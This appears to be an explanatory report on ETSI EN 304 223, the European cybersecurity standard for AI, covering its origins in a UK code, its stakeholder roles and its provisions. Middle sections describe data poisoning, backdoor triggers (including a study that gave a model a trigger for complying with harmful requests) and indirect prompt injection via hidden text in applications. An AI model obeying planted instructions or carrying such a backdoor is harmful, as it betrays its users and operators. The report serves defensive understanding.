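# ETSI EN 304 223: the European standard for the cybersecurity of AI models and systems

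## What did ETSI publish?

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard that sets minimum cybersecurity requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) models and systems. The requirements apply to organisations that build or run such systems or control their data, and they cover everything from the first design decisions to the deletion of a retired model. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the text on 8 December 2025 and published it the same month. The document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is free to download. It has 16 pages, and the requirements fill six of them.

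### ETSI and its documents

ETSI is a not-for-profit membership organisation, founded in 1988 and based at Sophia Antipolis in southern France. At the end of 2024 it had 938 members from 64 countries, including large and small companies, universities, research institutes and government departments. It is best known for its work on mobile telephony, from GSM to 5G. The European Union recognises ETSI, CEN and CENELEC as the three European standards organisations.

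A technical standard is a published set of requirements that many organisations can apply in the same way. Familiar standards make products work together. For example, a phone from one maker can connect to another company's network because both follow the same specification. Most of the requirements in EN 304 223 instead cover what organisations do, such as analysing threats, testing a model before release, keeping records and telling customers about known weaknesses. The standard doesn't specify any signals or file formats.

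Following a standard is voluntary unless something, usually a law or a contract, makes it binding. A company that claims conformity has to meet every requirement that applies to it, which gives the claim a fixed meaning. Under EN 304 223, an organisation that works with an external provider has to carry out a due diligence assessment. ETSI also recommends that the organisation make sure the provider adheres to the standard, which can spread its use.

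ETSI issues several kinds of document, and two of them matter here. A Technical Specification (TS) can contain requirements, but the committee that drafted it also approves it. According to ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports*, this is the format for requirements that people need quickly. A European Standard (EN) can contain the same requirements, word for word, but it needs the approval of national standards organisations, which then have to adopt it in their own countries. An EN is therefore no stricter than a TS. It has wider backing, and it displaces national standards that conflict with it. (A third kind, the Technical Report, only explains and may not contain requirements at all.)

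ETSI published the AI requirements first as a Technical Specification and then as a European Standard (EN). Its Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence issued the specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, following a voluntary UK government code of practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* described that text as 13 principles expanding to 72, and the EN has the same totals. The EN is numbered V2.1.1 because ETSI counts the Technical Specification as version 1.

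### The vote and the dates

Once a committee has approved a draft EN, ETSI's secretariat sends it to the national standards organisations. Each organisation consults interested parties in its country, collects comments and casts the country's vote within the same 90-day period, according to ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023). People outside ETSI can comment through their national body. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, each country's vote has a weight agreed by the members, and a draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour, not counting abstentions.

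If the vote succeeds and nobody has made a technical comment, meaning one that would add, remove or change a provision, the secretariat finalises and publishes the text. If there are technical comments, the committee meets to discuss them, and the national organisations hold a second vote on any changes it makes. The second vote lasts 60 days, according to ETSI's list of milestones.

The combined enquiry and vote on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI gives 8 December as the adoption date and records publication in the same month, which left no time for a 60-day second vote. The national consultations therefore produced no technical changes. This is some evidence of broad acceptance, though it may also mean that few national bodies examined the text closely. *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's own magazine, mentions consultation through the national bodies of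 more than 30 European countries but does not describe their responses.

ETSI uses this procedure for standards that its own members propose. A separate procedure applies when the European Commission requests a standard to support an EU law. Only the second procedure can lead to a harmonised standard, which gives manufacturers a legal advantage, and EN 304 223 did not go through it.

A successful vote creates duties for the national organisations but not for companies. Under ETSI's rules of procedure (ETSI, 2026), the EN counts as adopted in every country of the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), however that country voted. Countries outside both groups, such as the United Kingdom, adopt it only if they voted in favour. The British Standards Institution casts the UK's vote. Each national organisation then has to make the EN a national standard, either by publishing the identical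 text or by announcing that it endorses it, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with the EN.

ETSI set three deadlines for this:

- 31 March 2026 for announcing the EN at national level
- 30 September 2026 for publishing or endorsing it as a national standard
- 30 September 2026 for withdrawing conflicting national standards

Some countries moved much faster. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), dates the Slovenian edition to 6 January 2026.

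Both editions predate the announcement that made the standard widely known. ETSI's press release (2026) is dated 14 January 2026, and most news coverage began the next day, so many accounts place the standard in January, more than a month after its adoption. The copy of the release that TelecomTV published as *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI* also includes ETSI's claim to have produced the first globally applicable European Standard for AI cybersecurity.

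### What the document covers

ETSI describes the standard's contents as "baseline security requirements for AI models and systems". The requirements are a minimum, which organisations with more to lose would be expected to exceed. They concern cybersecurity, meaning protection against people who try to manipulate a system, steal from it or disable it. The document mostly does not cover whether a model is fair, accurate or beneficial, except where a weakness in one of these areas could help an attacker.

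The standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A simple statistical model for spotting fraud would fit that definition, and ETSI's magazine article lists a machine-learning fraud detector among the cases in the implementation guide, along with customer-service chatbots and a law firm's research tool. The scope clause includes systems with deep neural networks, the layered mathematical structures behind most current AI, and gives generative AI as an example. Some coverage treated this as a limit, including Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, which describes the scope as AI systems that rely on deep neural networks.

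The document's only exclusion is that it is "not designed for academics" who create and test AI systems purely for research and will not deploy them. Because the sentence mentions only academics, it is somewhat unclear whether a company's internal research model is also excluded. The explanation that follows, about systems "which are not going to be deployed", suggests that the exclusion depends on whether a system will be deployed.

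The standard has 13 principles, each a short instruction such as "Secure the supply chain". The 72 numbered provisions under these principles contain the actual requirements and recommendations. ETSI groups the principles into five phases of an AI system's life, and some phases have far more provisions than others.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | 26 |
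| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing and evaluation | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 |

Almost four-fifths of the provisions thus fall under the first two phases. This share overstates the emphasis on work before launch, because the phases serve more as headings than as a timetable. For example, secure development includes the duty to maintain a plan for handling security incidents and the duty to warn users before updating a model, which can only arise once people are using the system.

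The provisions are numbered consistently. In "Provision 5.2.3-2.1", 5.2.3 is the clause that contains Principle 7, on the supply chain. The 2 refers to the second provision in that clause, and the final 1 refers to a subsidiary provision that adds to it.

Most principles open with a list of related publications by bodies such as the US standards agency NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Google. ETSI classes every outside reference as informative, meaning that conformity does not depend on it, and the standard lists no binding references. Two companion documents, TR 104 128 (the implementation guide) and TS 104 216 (on assessing conformity), are also informative.

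### "Shall" and "should"

How binding a provision is depends on its verb. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet in order to conform and "from which no deviation is permitted". "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that ETSI considers particularly suitable or prefers. An organisation can disregard every "should" and still claim conformity. "May" gives permission, and "can" only states that something is possible. The rules forbid "must" except in direct quotations, so its absence from EN 304 223 is no indication of how strict the standard is.

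A single provision often contains both "shall" and "should". Provision 5.1.3-1 begins with the requirement that Developers and System Operators "shall" analyse threats and manage the security risks to their systems. The next sentence recommends that this analysis "should" include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious material in the training data. A company that analysed the threats to its system but left out data poisoning would have ignored ETSI's recommendation without breaching the wording of that provision.

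### Who has to act

Nearly every provision assigns its task to one or more groups of stakeholders. ETSI defines five.

*Developers* are the organisations and individuals responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. The definition covers both proprietary and open-source models, although ETSI says some of the provisions for Developers are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models. It does not list which.

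*System Operators* are businesses and organisations responsible for deploying an AI system within their infrastructure or maintaining it afterwards. The definition includes contractors who do this for a client. Unlike the definition of Developers, it does not mention individuals.

*Data Custodians* control the permissions for the data a system needs and maintain that data's integrity. The role also includes those who set the policies for using the data. A system can have several Data Custodians, since some of its data may come from the organisation that deploys it and some from public databases.

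*End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the system. The standard mentions them mainly as people the other groups have to inform and protect, but one provision requires them, along with everyone else who handles sensitive data, to protect that data against unauthorised access.

ETSI defines the group *Affected Entities* as individuals and technologies "that are not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this covers everyone a system does not affect, the opposite of what the name suggests. The next sentence adds that these individuals do not necessarily interact with the system. ETSI probably means people and technologies that are affected by an AI system without using it. The error matters little in practice, because the group appears in only one provision, which recommends supporting them during and after a security incident.

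One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. Suppose a bank trains a model on its own payment records and connects it to its payment system to flag suspected fraud. The bank is a Developer because it created the model and a System Operator because it deployed the model in its own infrastructure, so it has to meet the provisions for both roles. If it controls access to the payment records, it is also a Data Custodian. The analysts who read the alerts are End-users, and a customer whose payment the system blocks is an Affected Entity in the likely sense of the term.

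If the bank instead bought a finished model from a software company, the supplier would be the Developer and the bank only the System Operator. The provisions on passing information from one role to the other, such as security test results, would then apply between two firms. But the definition of a Developer includes anyone who adapts a model, so if the bank retrained the purchased model on its own records, it would also be a Developer, alongside its supplier.

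## Which attacks on AI systems is the standard meant to counter?

EN 304 223 addresses attacks that exploit the way AI models learn and respond, as well as ordinary attacks on the software around them. In the introduction, ETSI argues that AI needs special attention because it differs from traditional software, and gives data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection as examples of the risks. Provision 5.1.3-1, on analysing threats, gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples. Of these five terms, the standard defines only data poisoning and model inversion.

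### Why a trained model is vulnerable

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary fraud filter, for example to hold any large payment to a new account, and can find and correct a faulty rule in the code. Developers train a machine-learning model instead of writing its rules. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), they run the model repeatedly on examples with known answers and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is accurate enough. A bank would train a fraud model on past payments, each labelled "fraudulent" or "legitimate".

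A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. The model also retains information about the data, which its answers can reveal. Testing cannot rule out hidden faults because there are usually too many possible inputs to check.

Faults are also harder to repair in AI systems than in ordinary software. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), the effect of malicious training data is extremely difficult to undo without significant retraining. Retraining takes large amounts of reliable data and computing power.

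Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, are also vulnerable because they are trained to follow instructions but cannot reliably tell who gave them. They receive the operator's instructions, the user's question and any document they work on as a single stretch of text, so a sentence in a web page or an email can have the same effect as a command from the user.

ETSI's threat ontology sorts attacks by whether they make a model "do, learn or reveal the wrong things". Data poisoning affects what a model learns. Adversarial inputs and indirect prompt injection affect what it does once it is in use. Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction make it reveal information about its training data or its workings.

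### Data poisoning

Attackers can sometimes poison a model without access to the developer's systems. Much training data comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish malicious material and wait for developers to collect it. Attackers with access to a dataset can also change existing examples, their labels or their order.

Some attackers want the model to perform badly, either in general or on particular tasks. If someone relabelled enough fraudulent payments as legitimate, a bank's model would learn to let similar payments through. Others plant a backdoor during training. This is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally until the attacker uses the trigger after deployment, so standard tests can easily miss the backdoor.

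Poisoning can spread from one organisation to another because many companies take a model trained by someone else and adapt it with their own data. ETSI warns in its ontology that this further training does not necessarily remove the effects of poisoning. Models that keep learning from their users remain exposed to poisoning after release. ETSI's problem statement describes a chatbot from 2016 that began to post highly offensive messages within hours because internet trolls had manipulated it, although ETSI discusses the case under bias, not poisoning.

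The problem statement also uses "poisoning" for tampering with the learning algorithm and for replacing a finished model with another. The definition in EN 304 223 covers only malicious data in training datasets.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning in the main training phase of LLMs assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. This made large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more text and an attacker could not realistically plant 0.1% of a huge dataset. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI and data science, published a paper testing that assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025)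 found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The researchers trained LLMs from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of computing power, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

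The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50.

The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The results were similar across sizes, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

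In two further sets of experiments, the attack's success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In one, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present.

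Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code, for example, might need more documents than one that produces gibberish. The largest model that the researchers trained is also small compared with leading commercial systems, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. When the researchers trained the German-switching models on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, the attack slowly became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had only three cases to compare and did not propose a rule. They also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the dataset, which a developer's filters might prevent.

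Even so, the result makes poisoning a more realistic threat to large models and casts some doubt on an example in the standard. Provision 5.2.2-2 suggests limiting how fast customers can query a model, partly so that attackers cannot "rapidly poison" it. If a few hundred examples are enough to poison a model, a rate limit may not help much, although Souly and colleagues did not test poisoning through customer queries. ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to record where their public training data came from.

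### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to produce a wrong result. The attacker needs to control the input but not the model or its training data. According to ETSI's problem statement, changing a few pixels can make a system misidentify an image, and researchers showed in 2018 that a small change to a traffic sign could completely alter how a system interpreted it. The threat ontology gives the example of a malware author who modifies a program until a machine-learning security product classifies it as harmless. A fraudster might similarly vary the size and timing of payments until a bank's model stops flagging them.

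ETSI also calls these evasion attacks. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, so there may be no sign of an intrusion. The victim can no longer rely on the model's decisions, and the damage depends on what those decisions control. A mislabeled photo hardly matters, but a self-driving car that misreads a sign could cause an accident.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. ETSI's problem statement says that many theoretical attacks on AI are only of academic interest, because attackers lack a motive or a reward. Adversarial inputs are most plausible where somebody profits from a wrong decision, as with malware, fraud and advertising. In 2019, for instance, researchers produced adversarial examples for eight classifiers then on the market that recognise online adverts by their content.

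### Indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to make the model misbehave. In an indirect one, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the system will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the system, only a way to get the model to read the text. The user may ask for a summary of a document without knowing that it contains commands.

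If a company uses a chatbot to screen job applications, an applicant could include text that a human would overlook but that instructs the chatbot to recommend them. ETSI's implementation guide rates this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The guide doesn't give a reason, but job applications come from outsiders with something to gain, while employees write most internal documents.

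If the system can only produce text, the attacker can falsify a summary or a recommendation. If it can also open files, send emails or make bookings, the attacker may be able to trigger those actions with the user's permissions. The guide warns that attackers can coerce such systems, and lists unauthorised access and data theft among the possible results. This makes the attack especially serious for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

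To defend against the attack, the guide recommends checking inputs. It also advises Developers to warn System Operators if a summarising tool may be vulnerable, so that the operators can check PDF files. These checks can fail because a malicious instruction can look like any other sentence, and attackers can reword it. In one of the guide's scenarios, attackers use emoticons to get past a chatbot's safety measures, and the organisation has to build new filters. Restricting what the system can do is more dependable, because it limits the damage even if an injection succeeds. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires this by allowing an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems.

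### Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction

An attacker can carry out all three attacks by querying a model and studying its answers. For a commercial model, the attacker may need only a customer account.

*Model inversion* recovers information about the training data. Many models return a confidence score with each answer. An attacker who varies the input to raise this score can sometimes produce something that resembles a training example, such as a face used to train a facial recognition system. If the training data includes personal data, the people it describes lose some of their privacy.

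*Membership inference* establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record and looks for signs that the model was trained on it, such as an unusually confident answer. This can be harmful even though the attacker learns only a yes or no. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who knew that a person's record was in the data would also know the diagnosis. EN 304 223 does not define membership inference, and it defines "inference" only in the general sense of drawing conclusions from premises.

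*Model extraction* produces a copy of the model. The attacker sends it many queries and uses the answers to build another model that behaves in a similar way. ETSI's problem statement cites a 2016 paper in which researchers from Cornell Tech, EPFL and the University of North Carolina effectively reproduced the functionality of a machine-learning system. The owner may lose trade secrets and a commercial advantage. A copy also helps with other attacks, because the attacker can try out adversarial inputs on it without alerting the owner. (Stealing the model's files would achieve the same thing, but it requires a break-in.)

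Attackers can also combine methods. The problem statement describes an attacker who adds synthetic examples to the training data so that the finished model leaks information about the rest of the data when given certain inputs.

### Which attacks the standard names

The standard gives these attacks very uneven attention:

| Attack | Does the standard define it? | Where does it appear? |
|---|---|---|
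| Data poisoning | Yes | Introduction, provision 5.1.3-1 and four other provisions |
| Adversarial inputs | Yes, as "adversarial attack" | Provision 5.1.2-2 |
| Indirect prompt injection | No | Introduction only |
| Model inversion | Yes | Provision 5.1.3-1 |
| Membership inference | No | Provision 5.1.3-1 |
| Model extraction | No | Not by name, but provisions 5.2.2-2 and 5.2.5-4 mention reverse engineering |
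| Model obfuscation | No | Introduction only |

The most important gap is indirect prompt injection, which the standard mentions in its introduction but not in its requirements. The list of attacks in provision 5.1.3-1 begins with "such as", so other attacks belong in a threat analysis too, but an organisation that worked only through the named examples would miss indirect prompt injection. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 comes close to covering it by recommending that Developers check whether a model's outputs give System Operators or End-users "unintended influence over the system", but it doesn't mention outsiders such as the author of a malicious web page.

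Provision 5.1.2-2 offers a firmer basis, because it requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can withstand "adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and hidden instructions fit that description. The implementation guide supports this reading, because its advice on the provision includes checking inputs to prevent prompt injection. The standard therefore appears to require protection against hidden instructions, but readers must infer this from a definition and a non-binding guide.

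### The unexplained term "model obfuscation"

ETSI took the term "model obfuscation" from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), whose introduction gives the same examples of risks. The Code doesn't define the term, and neither does the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which takes its definitions from the Code. ETSI's implementation guide doesn't define it or list it as a common threat, and ETSI's threat ontology and problem statement don't use it.

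Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier*, a briefing on the UK Code, takes "model obfuscation" to mean that AI models are so complex that people struggle to understand how they work, which allows vulnerabilities to go unnoticed. That would be a property of models rather than an attack. It is also an odd use of "obfuscation", which normally means deliberate concealment. ETSI's problem statement uses the word in its normal sense when it discusses "malware obfuscation", which is disguising malicious software to get past detection tools. By analogy, "model obfuscation" could mean hiding malicious behaviour inside a model, as with a backdoor.

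Deloitte's reading of "model obfuscation" is probably right, because the sentence in the introduction is about how AI differs from traditional software. In that case, the closest provisions are 5.1.4-2, which recommends making outputs easy for people to assess, and 5.4.2-3, which recommends monitoring a system's internal states where this could help against security threats. If the term instead refers to hidden malicious behaviour, the provisions on poisoning and security testing are more relevant. No requirement depends on which meaning is correct.

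## Where did the requirements come from?

Most of the wording of EN 304 223 comes from the British government. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led work on international guidelines in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned them into a draft code, consulted on it in 2024 and published the final UK Code in January 2025. ETSI then issued the Code, with few changes, as a Technical Specification and later as a European Standard.

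| Version | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| International guidelines | 27 November 2023 | 17 topics in four phases |
| Draft UK Code | 15 May 2024 | 12 principles, 73 provisions |
| UK Code | 31 January 2025 | 13 principles, 72 provisions |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | 13 principles, 72 provisions |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | 13 principles, 72 provisions |

### The 2023 guidelines

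The NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and Nigeria. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the partners, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors in its copy.

The guidelines contain advice, not requirements. They describe a well-run provider of AI systems in sentences such as "You know where your assets reside". The agencies wanted providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because users often can't see enough of a system to judge its risks. EN 304 223 keeps this approach to responsibility.

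Eight of the 12 principles in the draft UK Code have the same titles as topics in the guidelines, for example "Secure your supply chain". The EN also contains whole phrases from the guidelines. The agencies advised providers to record the sources of their training data, a system's "intended scope and limitations", its guardrails, its potential failure modes and several other details. Provision 5.2.4-1.1 of the EN has almost the same list in the same order.

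### The draft code

DSIT published the draft in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, along with research on why a code was needed. In a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no cybersecurity practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. Only about a quarter expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products. There was less evidence of actual harm. A risk assessment for DSIT identified 22 attacks on AI systems, but only a few were real incidents; the rest were demonstrations.

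The draft already assigned tasks to particular groups and used "shall" and "should" as ETSI does. DSIT proposed making the code voluntary and then using it as the basis for a global standard. The department considered regulation but wanted more evidence and international agreement first.

### Who answered the consultation

DSIT planned to consult for eight weeks, until 10 July, according to its *Letter to the Chair of the Communications and Digital Committee* (2024). It kept the consultation open until 9 August. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Organisations sent 68% of them. The individuals who responded were mainly cybersecurity or IT professionals (44%) and academics (20%). NCSC counts ten responses from industry or trade associations, nine from membership bodies and five from governments in its slides, *Cyber Security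 of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

Of the 72 organisations that gave a headquarters location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% in the rest of Europe. That 7% is about five organisations, which is very few for a text that became a European Standard. Other Europeans could comment on the EN in 2025 through national consultations.

Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know. Only 32 gave reasons or evidence, partly because the form asked only opponents, of whom there were about 13, to explain their answer. With so few explanations, the written objections are hard to weigh. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of the respondents to a question mentioned it, which could be as few as five of the 32.

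Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the 12 principles, with support lowest for the principle on supply chains and highest for the one on staff awareness. Many supporters still wanted changes, and between 41 and 58 of them commented on the wording of each principle. Only four to nine opponents of each principle explained their answer.

Respondents were less satisfied with other parts of the draft. Of the 109 who answered, 62% supported the proposed stakeholder groups and 29% did not. Only 45% of 107 respondents thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, while 32% disagreed and 23% were unsure. DSIT nevertheless wrote that "a majority" had found the detail sufficient, and gave this as a reason not to add sub-provisions. Instead, it commissioned an implementation guide from the IT company Kainos.

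### The objections and the government's replies

Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary. The trade association techUK, which has more than 1,000 member companies, reported this view in its response, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). Its members broadly supported the principles, but most of those who contributed to the response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management, and to add AI-specific controls to those standards where necessary. They also considered the draft too immature to become an international standard.

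DSIT replied that most respondents supported its plan and that it was also working with other standards bodies. This doesn't really answer the concern about duplication. Many of the provisions, such as keeping an inventory of assets and having a plan for security incidents, are ordinary good practice for any software company. The case for a separate document is stronger for provisions on training data and system prompts, which are specific to AI.

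Other respondents wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. DSIT again cited the support for its own plan and put the global standard first. The government was separately planning binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. techUK worried that the voluntary code might become law, as an earlier UK code for internet-connected consumer devices had. It asked for a clearer plan.

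A third group wanted DSIT to work through other standards organisations or support American and EU initiatives. One techUK member thought the United States and China were very unlikely to accept a standard from a European organisation, and suggested working directly with the US standards agency NIST.

DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI published the Technical Specification less than three months after the UK Code. But DSIT's reasons did not cover whether countries outside Europe would accept the result. DSIT had named ETSI in the call for views and planned to submit the code there in September 2024, so the government already favoured this route when it consulted on it.

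### What changed after the consultation

DSIT added a thirteenth principle to the final Code because of the feedback and to align the Code with international definitions of the AI lifecycle. The principle covers the end of a system's life, when an organisation transfers a model or its training data to another organisation or decommissions a system. DSIT rejected requests for provisions on ethics, bias and safety because it considered them outside the scope of a cybersecurity code.

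DSIT renamed "data controllers" as "data custodians" after respondents pointed out that data protection law already uses "data controller" for whoever decides how and why to use personal data. DSIT also extended the definition to those who set policies for using data.

DSIT added "affected entities" because respondents thought "end-users" left out technology affected by AI and consumers affected by its creation or use. This confirms the likely meaning of the term in EN 304 223. ETSI copied the confusing definition from DSIT.

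Many individual provisions changed too. Some became stricter and others became weaker:

| Subject | Draft Code | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes for checking that model files are authentic | Developers should document them | Developers shall release them |
| Logging | System Operators should log all inputs and outputs | System Operators shall log system and user actions |
| Guidance for users | Developers should provide it | System Operators shall provide it |
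| Restoring a system after an attack | System Operators shall be able to restore a known good state | System Operators should ensure that this is possible |
| Public training data | Developers and data controllers shall validate that it won't compromise security | Developers shall document where it came from and how they use it |
| Safeguards around model outputs | Developers and System Operators shall provide them through non-AI components and processes | No equivalent requirement |
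| Red teaming | Evaluations should include it or other adversarial testing | No mention |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If someone alters the file, the hash changes, so customers can check whether they have received the genuine model.

The 2023 guidelines also recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT removed the provision from the Code after some respondents called the testing requirements too prescriptive and noted the lack of an agreed international framework for red teaming. The final Code still requires security testing but does not specify a method.

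The change on public training data made the Code more realistic but less protective. A developer can't easily confirm that billions of web pages are harmless. Records of where the data came from can help developers investigate an attack but don't prevent one.

DSIT also added one of the most important requirements, provision 2.2 on designing systems to withstand adversarial attacks, after a few consultation respondents suggested wording on system design. It became provision 5.1.2-2 of the EN, which covers indirect prompt injection better than any other provision.

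### From the UK Code to the Technical Specification

When DSIT published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it said it would submit the text to ETSI as the basis for TS 104 223 and update the Code to match the result. In its press release on the specification, ETSI (2025) credited its committee, whose members come from governments, international organisations and the cybersecurity field, but did not mention the UK Code.

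The committee changed very little. All 72 provisions of the Code reappear in the same order under a new numbering system, so that 7.2.1 in the Code, for example, is 5.2.3-2.1 in the specification. Apart from spelling and the removal of footnotes, 67 of them are identical. The other five have small changes:

| UK Code | TS 104 223 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 5.1.2-7 | External providers should follow "the present document" instead of the Code |
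| 5.4 | 5.2.1-4 | Adds a reference to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data |
| 5.4.1 | 5.2.1-4.1 | Adds a reference to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source |
| 8.3 | 5.2.4-3 | Developers "can", instead of "may", share their log of configuration changes |
| 13.1 | 5.5.1-1 | Corrects a sentence about protecting AI against security issues |

None of these changes makes a provision stricter or weaker, but the two added references are confusing. Clause 5.2.3 covers the supply chain and contains little about securing data. The more relevant provision, on separate environments for training data, is in clause 5.2.2. Neither clause mentions open source, although 5.2.3 covers poorly documented external models. ETSI may have swapped the two numbers.

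DSIT's draft contained similar references, which DSIT removed from the final Code, so ETSI may have worked partly from an earlier version. The EN repeats both references.

ETSI made larger changes to the supporting text. It extended the definition of System Operators to include those who maintain a system, and added notes on how Developers and System Operators relate to roles in the EU's AI Act. It also removed the Code's definition of "inference attack" and a table of example organisations. According to the table, companies that only sell AI models, without developing or deploying them, would probably be outside the Code's scope. Such companies still don't seem to fit ETSI's definitions of a Developer or a System Operator, but ETSI doesn't say so.

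### From the Technical Specification to the European Standard

All 72 provisions are worded the same in the ETSI specification and the EN, so an organisation that already meets the specification's provisions has nothing new to do under the EN. NCSC linked the upgrade to alignment with the EU's AI Act, but the upgrade added no requirements.

ETSI rearranged the introduction and scope, renamed the clause on stakeholders and added a reference to its guidance on assessing conformity. The definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a remnant of the text's origin, but ETSI never explains in the standard which code this is.

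The most significant change is that the EN lists 21 outside documents only as informative references. The Technical Specification had listed them as normative references, which ETSI describes as "necessary for the application of the present document".

The original list of binding documents was an odd mix of ISO/IEC 27001, corporate frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon, and both the draft and final versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, among others. Some entries had no date, including the OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security. Under ETSI's rules, the latest version of an undated reference applies, so edits to the guide could in theory have changed what the specification required.

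It was never clear what organisations had to do with these documents. No provision required them to comply with any of the 21, and ETSI described the lists under the principles as signposting. A cautious company might still have thought it had to follow them all, and a strict assessor could have asked for evidence that it did.

The EN removes this uncertainty. A company can claim conformity without ISO/IEC 27001 certification, for example. But assessors may also have less to judge vague provisions against. Provision 5.2.3-1 requires "secure software supply chain processes" without defining them. Under the specification, an assessor could have pointed to CISA's material on software bills of materials (lists of the components in a piece of software), but the EN treats that material as suggested reading, and a company can choose another method.

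## What does it require when an AI system is designed?

The first four principles of EN 304 223 cover staff training, secure design, threat analysis and human responsibility. Of their 26 provisions, 18 include at least one requirement, and the other eight contain only recommendations. Principle 4, on human responsibility, is the least strict, with one requirement and four recommendations.

### The guide and its shopping chatbot

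Most provisions are only a sentence or two long. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as TR 104 128, explains them over more than 70 pages. For each provision, ETSI describes the failure it is meant to prevent and suggests measures for four scenarios:

- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's language model
- a software company that trains an openly available model further to detect fraud
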